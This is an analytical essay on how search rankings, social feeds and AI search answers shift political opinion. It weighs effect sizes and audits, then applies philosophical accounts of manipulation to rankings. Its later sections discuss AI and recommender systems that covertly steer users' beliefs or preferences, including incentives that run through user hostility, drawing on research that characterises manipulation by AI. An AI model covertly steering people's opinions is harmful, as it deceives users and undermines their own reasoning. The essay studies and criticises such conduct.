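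Order could also affect what the model writes. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that summaries gave too much weight to the beginning of the source text in 5.9% of cases and changed its framing, as measured by sentiment, in 21.9%. If models also give too much weight to the first search results they read, a change in ranking could alter an answer without the user seeing the list. The study did not measure whether the differences it found changed anyone's opinion.

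### What audits of real systems find

Audits examine what deployed systems show people. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from about 24,000 conversations between March and May 2025. Of these citations, 9% were to news outlets. The table shows shares of each provider's news citations.

| Provider | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets | Twenty most-cited outlets |
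|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 67.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 31.9% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 28.5% |

Most of the remaining citations were to outlets in the political centre, and Reuters alone received 22.8% of OpenAI's. The labels are based on which outlets registered Democrats and Republicans shared on Twitter, so they describe audiences more than articles. A left-leaning outlet is one that mostly Democrats shared.

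The skew is large, but its meaning depends on the baseline. About 90% to 96% of the news citations went to outlets rated high in quality. If fewer right-leaning outlets have such ratings, a preference for quality alone could produce a political skew. Earlier audits of Google's search results, which Yang reviews, also found a left lean and a concentration on a few popular outlets. AI search may have inherited both from the search engines it relies on.

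The direction of the skew also varies. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined an Icelandic public service that used AI to answer questions. Of the references the researchers could match to a surveyed news outlet, 57% went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. In 287 answers, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

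*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared AI citations with visits to news sites across many more countries. It measured concentration by adding up the squares of each outlet's share. In the median country, citations were more concentrated than visits for every assistant, from 1.23 times as concentrated for Grok to 2.08 times for Gemini. Some of this extra concentration is unavoidable because an answer can cite only a few sources. Carragher did not consider the order of citations, so the audit measures selection but not ranking.

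Few users seem to follow the citations. A field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, cited by Carragher, estimated that people click on about one in twenty AI citation links. Yang also looked at 1,534 cases in which users chose the better of two answers that both cited news, and found no significant relationship between their choices and the political leaning or quality of the sources. The users may not have looked at the sources, or may have had no strong preference about them.

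The choice of sources can do harm even when few readers click on them, because a source's slant can reach readers through the answer itself. But counting citations doesn't measure that slant. An answer could cite three left-leaning newspapers only for the date of an election, or cite a centrist news agency and leave out one side's best argument. The 0.4-point shift that Xu and colleagues found cannot simply be applied to deployed assistants either, because the researchers had told the model to take one side. A better estimate would require testing how real answers to disputed questions affect people's opinions, compared with balanced answers drawn from the same sources.

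Audits are even weaker evidence of intent. Yang writes that the citation patterns could come from how a model interprets a question, retrieves information or selects sources, and that outside observers cannot tell these apart. The language of a question alone can produce a skew. Carragher found that, among citations to a country's outlets, the share going to state-controlled media rose from 6.0% to 16.7% when people asked questions in that country's language instead of English, mainly because of Russia and China. The models may simply have found more state media in Russian and Chinese. Similarly, the Icelandic broadcaster could be missing because of a deliberate exclusion, a gap in the search index or a block on automated access to its site. Identifying the cause would require the service's instructions and retrieval records, which a list of citations does not contain.

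## Putting the effect sizes on one scale

In the US online experiment, a biased search ranking raised the number of people supporting a candidate by 37%, or 18.6 percentage points. The relative increase, 37%, is called vote manipulation power (VMP). In India, the VMP was 10.6%, or 3.6 percentage points. The effect on X was measured on a 100-degree scale, where moving hostile posts down the feed warmed feelings towards the other party by an average of about 2 degrees. That could mean that everybody moved by 2 degrees or that one person in ten moved by 20.

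### The persuasion rate

Economists face the same problem when they compare advertising, canvassing and news coverage. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, use the persuasion rate wherever they can. It estimates what percentage of the people who receive a message, and are not already persuaded, change their behaviour because of it:

f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the message asks, eT and eC are the shares who receive it, and y0 is the share who would have done it without any message. Suppose a campaign's leaflets raise turnout by one percentage point. If 10% of the treatment group received a leaflet and 80% would have voted anyway, only 2% of the group received a leaflet and would not otherwise have voted. The one-point increase is half of that 2%, so the persuasion rate is 50%.

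Differences in exposure can make similar effects look very different. Access to Fox News raised the Republican vote in American towns by 0.4 percentage points in 2000, access to an independent Russian channel raised the anti-government vote by 2.2 points in 1999, and free copies of the Washington Post raised the Democratic vote in Virginia by 11.2 points in 2005. After adjusting for exposure, DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate persuasion rates of 11.6%, 10.2% and 20.0%, respectively.

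The same calculation works for the US online search experiment, with the neutral group as the control. After searching, 377 of the 700 people in that group chose Julia Gillard and 323 chose Tony Abbott. Gillard had 489 votes in the group whose ranking favoured her, 112 more than in the neutral group, and Abbott had 472 in the group whose ranking favoured him, 149 more. Together the rankings added 261 votes out of a possible 700, a persuasion rate of 37%. This matches the VMP because the race started level. The VMP divides the gain by the number of people who already supported the candidate, while the persuasion rate divides it by the number who did not, and in a level two-way race those numbers are equal.

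With three candidates, they are not. In India, 728 people supported the favoured candidate at the start and 1,422 did not. A gain of 77 votes is therefore a persuasion rate of 5.4%, about half the VMP. (The experiment had no neutral group, so this uses the votes before the search as the baseline.)

Epstein and Robertson describe the Fox News effect as small compared with theirs, because Fox shifted less than 1% of votes. But that percentage is measured across whole towns, where most people were not watching Fox, while everyone in the search experiments saw the ranking. By persuasion rate, Fox was about twice as effective as the biased rankings in India. This comparison isn't entirely fair to the rankings, though, because Fox viewers had access to the channel for up to four years, while the average search lasted under five minutes.

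Most of the other studies don't fit the formula, which requires a yes-or-no outcome and a known rate of exposure. Feeling thermometers and seven-point scales have no natural line between persuaded and unpersuaded people. Channel position affects votes, but applying the formula would require deciding how many minutes of Fox count as exposure. Ballot order meets both requirements, since every voter sees the ballot, but ticking the first name may not involve persuasion. The formula is better suited to X's algorithm, which raised the share of people who considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points. If between 0% and 50% of users would have held that view anyway, and everyone used the feed they were given, the persuasion rate was between 5.5% and 11%.

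Even where the formula fits, its result can depend heavily on a guess about how many people saw the message. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric and donations, puts the persuasion rate of blame at 0.94% if the messages reached their whole potential audience, and at about 9.45% if they reached a tenth of it. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) makes the more basic objection that the usual formula generally does not estimate the causal effect, which is the share of unpersuaded people whom a message would persuade. According to the published version's abstract, the formula often overestimates this share. These problems could explain the gap between 10% and 12%, but not the gap between 5% and 37%.

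### The main results side by side

Standard deviations are a rougher scale, but they cover more of the evidence. To convert votes to this scale, I would have to assume that each vote reflects an underlying preference that varies by degree, and that these preferences follow a bell curve.

 

Near an even split, shifting everyone by 0.1 standard deviations then moves about 4% of people from one candidate to the other. We can check this rule against the X experiment. Switching the algorithm on moved an index of political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, which should correspond to about 5 percentage points. The separate questions moved by between 4.7 and 7.4 points.

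| What changed, and when | Participants | Exposure | Effect | Rough size in standard deviations | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence stories added to newscasts (selection), 1980 | 28 residents of New Haven | Four newscasts | Importance of defence +1.7 on a scale from 4 to 20 | Unknown | 24 hours later |
| Name order on ballots (order only), 1978–2002 | California voters | One ballot | Major parties: about 0 in general elections, +1.9 to +2.2 points in primaries | 0 to 0.05 | In the vote itself |
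| Fox News's channel position (order only), 2008 election | US voters | Years | Republican vote +0.3 points | 0.01 | In the vote itself |
| Search results, unfamiliar election (order only), 2013–14 | 2,100 Americans | 5 minutes | Favoured candidate +18.6 points | 0.5 | Immediately |
| Search results, current election (order only), 2014 | 2,150 Indian voters | 5 minutes | Favoured candidate +3.6 points | 0.1 | Immediately |
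| Ten results on a debated topic (order only), published 2021 | 364 people with mild views | One search | 0.67 on a seven-point scale between opposite rankings | 0.25 in each direction | Immediately |
| Newest-first feed on Facebook and Instagram (mainly order), 2020 | About 44,000 users | Three months | No detectable change in attitudes | Under 0.1 | End of trial |
| Hostile posts moved down on X (order only), 2024 | 727 US partisans | One week | Other party +2.1 degrees | 0.1 | One day later |
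| X's algorithm switched on (order and selection), 2023 | 1,206 users of the newest-first feed | Seven weeks | Opinions more conservative | 0.12 | End of trial |
| One-sided AI summary (selection and wording), 2025 | 2,004 Americans | One results page | 0.4 on a six-point scale | 0.3 to 0.4 | Immediately |

Three of the conversions depend on assumptions about how widely answers varied. The conversion for the ten results uses a spread of about 1.3 points, inferred from the average size of the attitude changes. The conversion for hostile posts uses an assumed spread of 20 degrees, and the one for AI summaries uses an assumed spread of 1 to 1.5 points.

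The largest effects come from people who had weak opinions or none, and who answered questions minutes after reading. The effects are around 0.1 standard deviations or less among people who knew the candidates or had used a platform for years. But the tiny figure for Fox's channel position averages over all households, so the effect on the people who watched more was much larger.

### From undecided voters to an election margin

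Epstein and Robertson use a short formula to estimate what a biased ranking could do to a two-candidate election:

W = i × u × VMP

The largest winning margin that the ranking could control is W = i × u × VMP, where i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. In the paper's example, 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and the VMP is 25%, so W is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2% of the vote. With India's overall VMP of 10.6%, W falls to about 0.85%.

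Even 0.85% is a high estimate, because India had three candidates and the favoured one started with about a third of the votes. The 3.6-point shift gives a more direct estimate. If the new votes come equally from both rivals, the favoured candidate's lead over each grows by 5.4 points among undecided voters. If they all come from the main rival, the lead over that rival grows by 7.2 points. Multiplying by the same 8% of the electorate gives a margin of between 0.4% and 0.6%.

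Margins this small can still matter. Epstein and Robertson point out that the 2010 Australian election was won by 0.24% of the vote, and that margins under 3% decide nearly a quarter of national elections worldwide. They also think a VMP of at least 20% would be fairly easy to achieve in a real election with better targeting. That is a guess, supported mainly by the Indian figures that exclude people who moved away from the favoured candidate.

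Zweig makes the same objection to this formula as to the VMP, but the objection fails in an evenly split two-candidate race, where the VMP equals the winning margin. Zweig concludes that a ranking could shift 2% to 4% of all voters, which matters in close American elections but less in European countries with many parties. This estimate sounds more modest than Epstein and Robertson's claims, but it implies a bigger effect on the result than their formula does, because it extends the Indian finding to people who have already decided.

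The formula is weakest in assuming that every undecided voter with internet access sees the biased list, that the shift lasts until election day, and that nothing counters it in the meantime. Each of these assumptions could be far from true. If half of the undecided voters searched for the candidates and half of the shift lasted until the vote, India's 0.85% would fall to about 0.2%. Rival campaigns, friends and news coverage could reduce it further, as could warnings like the banner that Epstein and colleagues tested.

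### The dispute over votes shifted

Epstein has also published estimates for actual American elections, the first from a study of the 2016 campaign. *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results* (Kruzel, 2019), a fact-check, describes that study. The researchers recruited 95 people, 21 of them undecided, and collected their search results over the last 25 days of the campaign. Crowdsourced workers rated the results, which on average favoured Hillary Clinton. From this, Epstein estimated that search bias might have shifted 2.6 to 10.4 million votes.

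Later estimates were similar or larger. The Western Journal's *Expert Reveals His Team Has Been Tracking Google Election Interference* reports an estimate that Google shifted up to six million votes to Joe Biden in 2020. In 2024, Epstein testified to Texas senators that Google had the power to shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in that year's presidential election.

In both ranges, the top figure is four times the bottom one. That would fit a VMP of 20% at the low end and 80% at the high end, but this is only an inference. Epstein did not answer when Kruzel asked about the formula and its assumptions. If the inference is right, the high figures depend on every undecided voter responding like the moderate Republicans in the Australian experiment, the most extreme subgroup in that sample. The low figure for 2016, 2.6 million, would imply 13 million undecided voters online, and using India's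 VMP instead would reduce that figure to about 1.4 million.

Ryan Singel of Stanford told Kruzel that the researchers never defined a biased result and instead asked strangers for their opinion. He also ridiculed them for discarding data from Gmail users, whose results looked less biased, because they suspected Google had identified those users and sent them neutral pages. Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University said the paper gave too little information to judge its estimate. The political scientist Michael McDonald, quoted in AlterNet's *Here's the bizarre truth behind the study Trump is using* (2019), doubted that results from an Australian election applied to American voters, who have party loyalties and plenty of other information.

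Google replied that it had "never re-ranked or altered search results to manipulate political sentiment". Epstein objected when Donald Trump tweeted in 2019 that Google had manipulated up to 16 million votes. He told Kruzel that he had never said Google deliberately manipulated the election. Barrett's *Hillary slams study showing Google helped her 2016* reports Epstein's reply to Clinton, in which he maintained that he had measured substantial bias in her favour.

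Epstein went further in later testimony. In 2023, he told a US Senate subcommittee that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Clinton "using subliminal techniques", and in Texas he said that Google had flipped hundreds of elections. These statements are hard to reconcile with his more careful replies in 2019.

Google's denial and Epstein's 2019 position are compatible, because a ranking can favour a candidate without anyone intending it. Results might lean towards Clinton because more of the well-regarded pages did. But nobody in the 2016 study measured whether biased results changed how people voted, so the vote estimates rely on laboratory figures. They are best read as what could happen under strong assumptions, and the upper ends are not credible even on that reading.

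### Why laboratory effects may be too high

Testing people on unfamiliar topics probably inflates the laboratory results more than anything else, since the shift was much smaller among voters who knew the candidates, both in India and in the later experiment with Trump and Clinton.

Experiments also make participants read the search results, while many undecided voters would never run such a search. This matters more for estimating the effect on an electorate than the effect on people who do search. If a third of undecided voters searched, the average shift across all of them would be a third of the laboratory figure, even if that figure were accurate for those who searched.

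Participants may also guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. To do so, they would have to notice which candidate the ranking favoured. In the US online experiment, the VMP was almost as high among people who showed no awareness of the bias as in the whole sample, so demand effects probably account for only a small part of the result.

Selective publication is harder to assess. Suppose a ranking's true effect equals one standard error, the typical size of a study's chance error. Only about one study in six would then find a significant effect in the right direction, and if journals published only those studies, the published estimates would average 2.5 times the true effect. The three San Diego experiments were small enough to be vulnerable to this, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that their small samples might have exaggerated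 the effect. The problem is less serious for the large Facebook and Instagram trials, which appeared in leading journals with null results.

### Why field effects may be too low

Field trials have the opposite weaknesses. Most last for weeks or months, and they change one source of political information while friends, television and other platforms stay the same. In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, Iyer and Schroeder (2023) argue that such changes rarely shift survey measures of settled attitudes. They cite an internal study at Facebook, where Iyer worked for more than four years. It had a larger sample than the 2020 trials, and big changes to the algorithm had no measurable effect on users' well-being either. In another study, a month away from Facebook changed what people reported experiencing but not their attitudes towards others.

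This is a good reason not to treat a null result as proof that feeds have no influence. But it is not evidence of a large hidden effect, because attitudes would also stay the same if feeds had little influence.

How much short trials understate the long-run effect depends on how quickly a shift in opinion fades, which almost nobody has measured. Epstein and Robertson speculate that hundreds of biased searches would make a shift stronger and stable. If each search added the same amount and half of any shift faded each week, one search a week would eventually build up to twice the effect of a single search. One search a day would build up to more than ten times the effect, if opinions had room to move that far. If half of the shift faded each day instead, weekly searches would hardly add up. The experiment by Epstein and colleagues on repeated searches took place in a single session, so it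 cannot distinguish these cases.

Individual trials also miss influence between people. Suppose a ranking moves each person directly by d, and people also move by a fraction m of the average change around them. A trial with a few thousand scattered users measures only d, while changing everyone's feed would eventually produce d / (1 − m). The five alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. If m is one half, the effect doubles, so a platform-wide change would reduce polarization by about 0.05. Reaching 0.1 would require an m of nearly three quarters. If people moved against the change around them, m would be negative and the trial would overstate the effect.

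Iyer and Schroeder say that nobody can randomly assign entire communities to use or avoid a platform for years. Shorter experiments are possible. King and colleagues randomized weeks instead of people in their experiment with newsrooms, which let them measure the effect on the national conversation as a whole. A platform could similarly vary its ranking by region or by week and survey people again months later, although a design that switched every week would miss effects that build up slowly.

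## When ordering true content counts as manipulation

Suppose a search company that supports zoos secretly lists the five favourable articles above the five critical ones. All ten are accurate and stay on the page. Most definitions of manipulation would cover this, but for different reasons. Those differences matter when the company discloses what it is doing, does it for a good cause, or leaves the order to an algorithm that nobody designed with a political aim.

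### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. They disagree about how to define it beyond that, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most definitions treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Reordering articles puts no pressure on anyone, so the case for calling it manipulation has to rest on trickery or on bypassing reason.

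*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decisions. An influence can be hidden even when people can see the thing that influences them. Smokers who see a graphic warning on a cigarette packet assume that health officials want them to stop. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings so that smokers would drink instead, smokers would see the same warnings but be wrong about their purpose. Susser and colleagues would call that influence hidden because it undermines an assumption that people can usually rely on.

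They also require that someone hides the influence on purpose. In *Online Manipulation*, only the hiding is strictly necessary, though manipulators typically exploit a weakness in how people decide and often target individuals. A companion article by the same three philosophers, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds targeting and exploiting weaknesses to the definition. Under that stricter definition, a slanted page that looks the same to everyone might not qualify as manipulation, while a personalised feed could.

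In one of their examples, a woman who loves martinis plans an evening of drinking, although she worries about her weight and agrees that she shouldn't. Her friends post ordinary articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing she will probably see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues hold that her friends manipulated her, even though she prefers the result, because they interfered in her decision without her knowledge. A company that secretly moved the same articles up her feed would be doing much the same thing.

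Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an action manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate, whether or not anything is hidden. It is hard to decide how much engagement is sufficient. A reader may think hard about the arguments in an article in favour of zoos without asking why they opened that article and not another. If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, it covers little more than hypnosis and subliminal advertising, and no ranking would qualify. But a definition that counts any non-rational influence would also cover dressing up for a job interview, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

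In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, emotions or attention fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice at hand. Because the ideals include attention, the account applies quite directly to ranking. A company would manipulate readers by trying to make them dwell on the less relevant articles. Noggle originally judged relevance by the manipulator's own view, whereas Jason Hanna and others use an objective standard. In 2025, Noggle widened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake.

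In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk says that a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons for doing so. The test is whether the manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed none. Klenk first called this careless influence, but he now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" suggested lazy people instead of scheming ones. Manipulation in this sense is common and often harmless, as when parents steer small children who cannot yet follow reasons.

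Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask when an AI system might manipulate people although nobody designed it to. They do not settle on a definition, but describe four things that one could include:

- **Incentive:** influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** one can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective.
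- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** people end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

### Rank as an implied claim

The best argument that a covert viewpoint ranking is manipulation treats rank as something close to a statement by the company. It has four premises:

1. People who use a search engine take a high rank as a sign that a page is relevant or good.
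2. The company knows this and secretly orders the pages by viewpoint instead.
3. People therefore form a false belief about why some pages are at the top, and this affects what they read and conclude.
4. Deliberately giving people a false belief in order to steer their opinions is manipulation, even if every sentence they read is true.

The search experiments suggest that people use rank to decide what to open, but not to decide how far to trust it. This reliance may be more limited than the argument implies, but it is enough for the argument, because a reader who opens only two articles relies on the ranking to make those two a sensible choice.

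Feeds are a harder case than search. Someone scrolling through posts may expect whatever is popular or entertaining, and probably doesn't take the top post as the best evidence on anything. A platform that secretly sorted political posts by viewpoint would still exploit users' assumption that nobody is doing this, but that assumption is vaguer than the one search users make.

Nobody has shown that a major search engine does what the second premise describes. Google denies doing it, and an audit that finds a political lean cannot establish why the lean exists. The argument is therefore about what would be true if a company did this.

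The third premise needs care, because the false belief cannot always be that the top articles are the most relevant. If all ten zoo articles are equally good, listing the favourable ones first is as accurate a relevance ranking as any other, so an honest search engine could have produced the same page.

Readers misunderstand how the order came about, and this affects what they can infer from it. If the articles were equally good and the engine broke ties at random, all five favourable articles would rank at the top once in 252 times. A reader who trusted the engine and saw that page could reasonably suspect that the favourable articles were better. When the company sorts by viewpoint, the same page appears every time, whether or not those articles are better, so the order is no evidence of their quality.

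Few people reason so explicitly, but they can make the same mistake without noticing. A reader may open the top two articles and treat them as a fair sample. If the articles were equally good and randomly ordered, both would favour zoos about 22% of the time, whereas sorting that puts pro-zoo articles first makes this happen every time.

As for the fourth premise, true statements can mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells them about real recent crashes. A search company, by contrast, may make no statement about the order of its results. It is more like a librarian who is asked for the best books on zoos and hands over a stack with the ones they agree with on top. The librarian hasn't said that the top book is the best, but knows the reader will think so.

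Relevance can include accuracy, popularity and date, so if a company gave one side slightly more weight, this would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary judgment about quality. But sorting the whole page by viewpoint is not ranking by relevance in any usual sense. The argument therefore succeeds against a search engine whose users expect relevance, and weakens as their expectations become less definite.

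### Neutral orders, scrolling and editors

A search company could reply that some article has to come first, so every ranking favours something. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how options are presented, make the same argument. A doctor who gives both the survival rate and the death rate must give one first, and a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample set in a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other. One passenger, Jones, deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival will be late for the interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what Jones did.

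The story shows that even if some influence is unavoidable, not every use of it is justified, but it doesn't show which uses are wrong. Jones could have tried not to bump anyone, whereas a search engine has to choose an order. The purpose of the list is a more useful guide. People use a search engine to find good answers, and an order that helps them do so can favour one side without wronging anybody. A company that secretly picks the order for a different purpose cannot use that defence.

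A procedure for ordering results can be neutral between two sides, although no single page can, since even an alternating list puts one side first. If the engine flipped a coin for each reader to decide which side came first, readers would read both sides equally on average. But equal treatment ignores differences in quality, so giving medical evidence and quackery equal prominence would favour the quackery.

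The lack of a neutral order is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to measure manipulation as a departure from what people would otherwise have believed. Carroll and colleagues ask what it would mean to have no recommender system. That could mean a random order, a newest-first feed, a competitor's algorithm or no platform at all, and each gives a different baseline. People's opinions would have changed under any of them, perhaps towards greater polarization. The argument from implied claims avoids this problem because it compares how a company ranks content with how it lets people think it does.

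Because readers can scroll down to the critical articles, the company has not coerced them, but it may still have manipulated them. Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Readers who believe that the best articles are at the top have a good reason to stop there, and the company is counting on it. Carroll and colleagues add that a search engine could even have coercive power over people who depend on it if it hid some of the results from them.

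Newspaper editors also decide what comes first, sometimes with political aims, but their readers mostly know this. Many people choose a newspaper for its outlook and take the front page as its editors' view of what matters. If an editor led with a story because an advertiser had secretly paid for it, readers would have the same complaint as users of the covert search ranking. Covert ranking is therefore hard to excuse by comparing it to newspapers, and some editing seems manipulative too.

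### Whether an algorithm can manipulate anyone

An algorithm that ranks posts by expected clicks has no political views. If manipulation requires an intention, such an algorithm seems unable to manipulate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses, including dropping the requirement, accepting that algorithms never manipulate, and saying that they manipulate only in a looser sense.

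Another response is to consider the people who run the algorithm. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means. A company that wants people to keep scrolling, and does not care how its algorithm keeps them there, seems to fit this description. According to Carroll and colleagues, platforms have had to deliberately rank angry posts and clickbait lower. They can hardly claim not to know what their algorithms tend to promote.

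But a company that aims for longer visits may change political opinion only as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues distinguish side effects from incentives by checking whether any path from a system's actions to its reward runs through the user's beliefs or preferences. Suppose angry posts attract clicks and also make people more hostile to the other party. The hostility is a by-product unless hostile people are easier to keep engaged, in which case one path to the reward runs through their hostility and the system has an incentive to increase it. This risk is greater when a system maximises engagement over months than when it only predicts the next click, because changing someone's views usually takes many steps.

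A system may have an incentive without acting on it. To tell whether it is acting on one, Carroll and colleagues, following Kenton and colleagues, suggest checking whether its behavior adapts when the incentive changes. If hostile people stopped being easier to engage, a system that had promoted angry posts to make people hostile would stop after retraining, while one that had promoted them for immediate clicks would continue. Outsiders can rarely run this test because platforms seldom give them access. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for their systems' safety whether or not the systems have intent.

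Klenk suggests that machines may be unable to avoid manipulation, because most of them do not understand causes, let alone reasons. Taken literally, this would make even an ordinary relevance ranking manipulative. The claim also seems dated, because current language models can explain reasons in detail, though they may still choose their words for some other purpose. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* raises the more practical worry that people who use generative AI may manipulate others unwittingly and without bad intentions.

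### Six cases

The table applies these definitions to six rankings in which every item is accurate and stays available. The last column lists which of Carroll and colleagues' four factors are likely present, counting the operator's intent as well as the system's.

| Case | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Faulty state of mind | Indifference to reasons | Factors present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
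| A relevance ranking happens to favour one side | No | No | No | No | Perhaps covertness |
| The operator secretly ranks by viewpoint | Yes | Probably | Yes | Usually | Intent, covertness |
| The operator does the same but discloses it | No | Unclear | Possibly | Usually | Intent |
| An optimizer maximises engagement, and nobody aimed it at politics | No | Possibly | No | Yes, but only into staying longer | Incentive, covertness, perhaps intent |
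| The operator secretly ranks to reduce hostility | Yes | Unclear | Probably not | Depends on the operator's reasons | Intent, covertness |
| The user chose the ranking | No | No | No | Usually not | Perhaps incentive |

Under all of the accounts, the relevance ranking is not manipulation, however many opinions it changes. That could change if the company learned that its ranking favoured one side. It would be fine to keep the ranking because it still finds the best pages, but keeping it for its political effect while telling users that relevance was the only consideration would come close to covert viewpoint ranking, even though nothing on the page had changed.

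Secret viewpoint ranking exposes a weakness in Klenk's definition. Suppose an engineer puts the favourable articles on top because he sincerely believes they contain the strongest arguments and wants people to see them. He cares about revealing reasons, so the definition does not cover his ranking. It would cover the same ranking by a colleague who wanted votes and would have promoted any pages that produced them. But both deceive users about how the ranking works, and it is hard to accept that only one is manipulating people.

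Noggle's original account has a similar gap, since the engineer thinks readers' attention is going where it should. But the engineer can still count as manipulating users under this account, because the engineer knows they have a false belief about the ranking and relies on it.

The accounts disagree most about the secret attempt to reduce hostility. Susser and colleagues would treat it like the articles about calories, as manipulation that happens to do some good. On Noggle's original account, an operator who thinks hostile posts get far too much attention is moving people closer to the ideal. For Klenk, the answer depends on whether the operator wants people to see reasons for thinking better of their opponents or only wants them to rate their opponents higher. The participants in the trial by Piccardi and colleagues had at least installed the extension themselves, so a platform that did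 the same to everyone without telling them would be a clearer example.

Susser and colleagues have the better view. A good aim may justify manipulation, but it is still manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, in which a man manipulates a friend into staying away from an abusive partner. He may be right to do so, but helping without manipulation would have been better. A platform usually has that alternative, because it can announce the ranking change and let people turn it off.

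A ranking that the user chose is the easiest case to defend. Carroll and colleagues note that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to help them learn more mathematics. But the choice has to be real. X shows its algorithmic feed by default, so most of its users have not chosen it in any strong sense. Consent can also weaken over time. Susser and colleagues compare digital platforms to eyeglasses, which people look through and stop noticing. Someone who picked a setting two years ago may have forgotten that it affects what they see.

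### When people know and still move

Susser and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration, so their decision is their own. The search experiments are a problem for this view, because people who noticed a biased ranking moved at least as far towards the favoured candidate as those who did not. If awareness does not protect people, it is less clear why it should separate manipulation from acceptable influence.

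The problem is smaller than it looks, because people can notice a slant without knowing its cause. A participant who saw that most of the top results favoured Julia Gillard may have concluded that she was the better candidate. That participant would have noticed the slant but held a false belief about how it arose, so the influence was still hidden in the relevant sense. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, which can include cases where the user knows that the system is influencing them.

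The warnings that Epstein and colleagues tested are better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. The warnings weakened the effect without removing it. However, people learned from them only which candidate the ranking favoured, not that anyone had arranged it to win votes. People who knew the purpose might have resisted more.

If the ranking still shifted opinion by a few points after full disclosure, Susser and colleagues could respond as they do to another martini example, in which friends openly parade drinks in front of someone who should not have one. In their view, a person who recognizes the temptation and gives in has acted for bad reasons but has not been manipulated.

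Klenk rejects this answer and gives an example close to a real feed. Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's algorithm favours emotional posts and knows that the radicals she follows want to push her buttons. She still leaves the site more resentful of the Left. Klenk thinks she has been manipulated. He also objects that if noticing an influence stopped it from being manipulation, whether someone had acted manipulatively would depend on how alert the victim was. Governments might then prefer to educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators.

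Susser and colleagues can answer part of this objection, because they also judge practices. A strategy designed to stay hidden can be manipulative even if an alert user notices it. They have less to say about an openly slanted ranking that still shifts opinions. On their account, a company could make a manipulative ranking acceptable by adding a clear notice, even if more than half of the effect remained, as it did with the warning banner in the experiment by Epstein and colleagues.

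*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, though using it can sometimes backfire. This seems about right for rankings. A hidden purpose is a strong reason to call a ranking manipulative. Disclosing the purpose removes the deception, but the remaining influence may still be unfair.

### What an effect size can settle

Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept", meaning that, like deception, it occurs only if it succeeds. A lie that nobody believes does not deceive anyone, and a covert ranking that affects nobody's decision is only an attempt at manipulation. Because success is so hard to establish, they focus on manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Klenk's definition concerns only what the manipulator does, so a failed attempt is manipulative too.

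Measured effects help show what a reasonable person should expect from changing the order. An official who secretly fixed the order of names to help a major-party candidate in a California general election would be attempting manipulation, though the method hardly works there. The same official could expect some success in a primary.

Effect sizes are a poor guide to how many people a ranking has manipulated. The 3.6-point shift in the Indian experiment, for example, is a net gain, so it leaves out changes that cancelled each other out. More importantly, Susser and colleagues hold that people can be manipulated even if they decide as they would have done anyway, because the interference affects how they reach the decision.

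On that view, what people read is a more direct measure than how they vote. Many participants in Draws and colleagues' experiment may have kept their opinion, but the ranking still shaped the evidence they based it on.

A large effect on opinion doesn't prove manipulation. A relevance ranking that puts the better-supported side first may change many people's minds, and on some questions it should.

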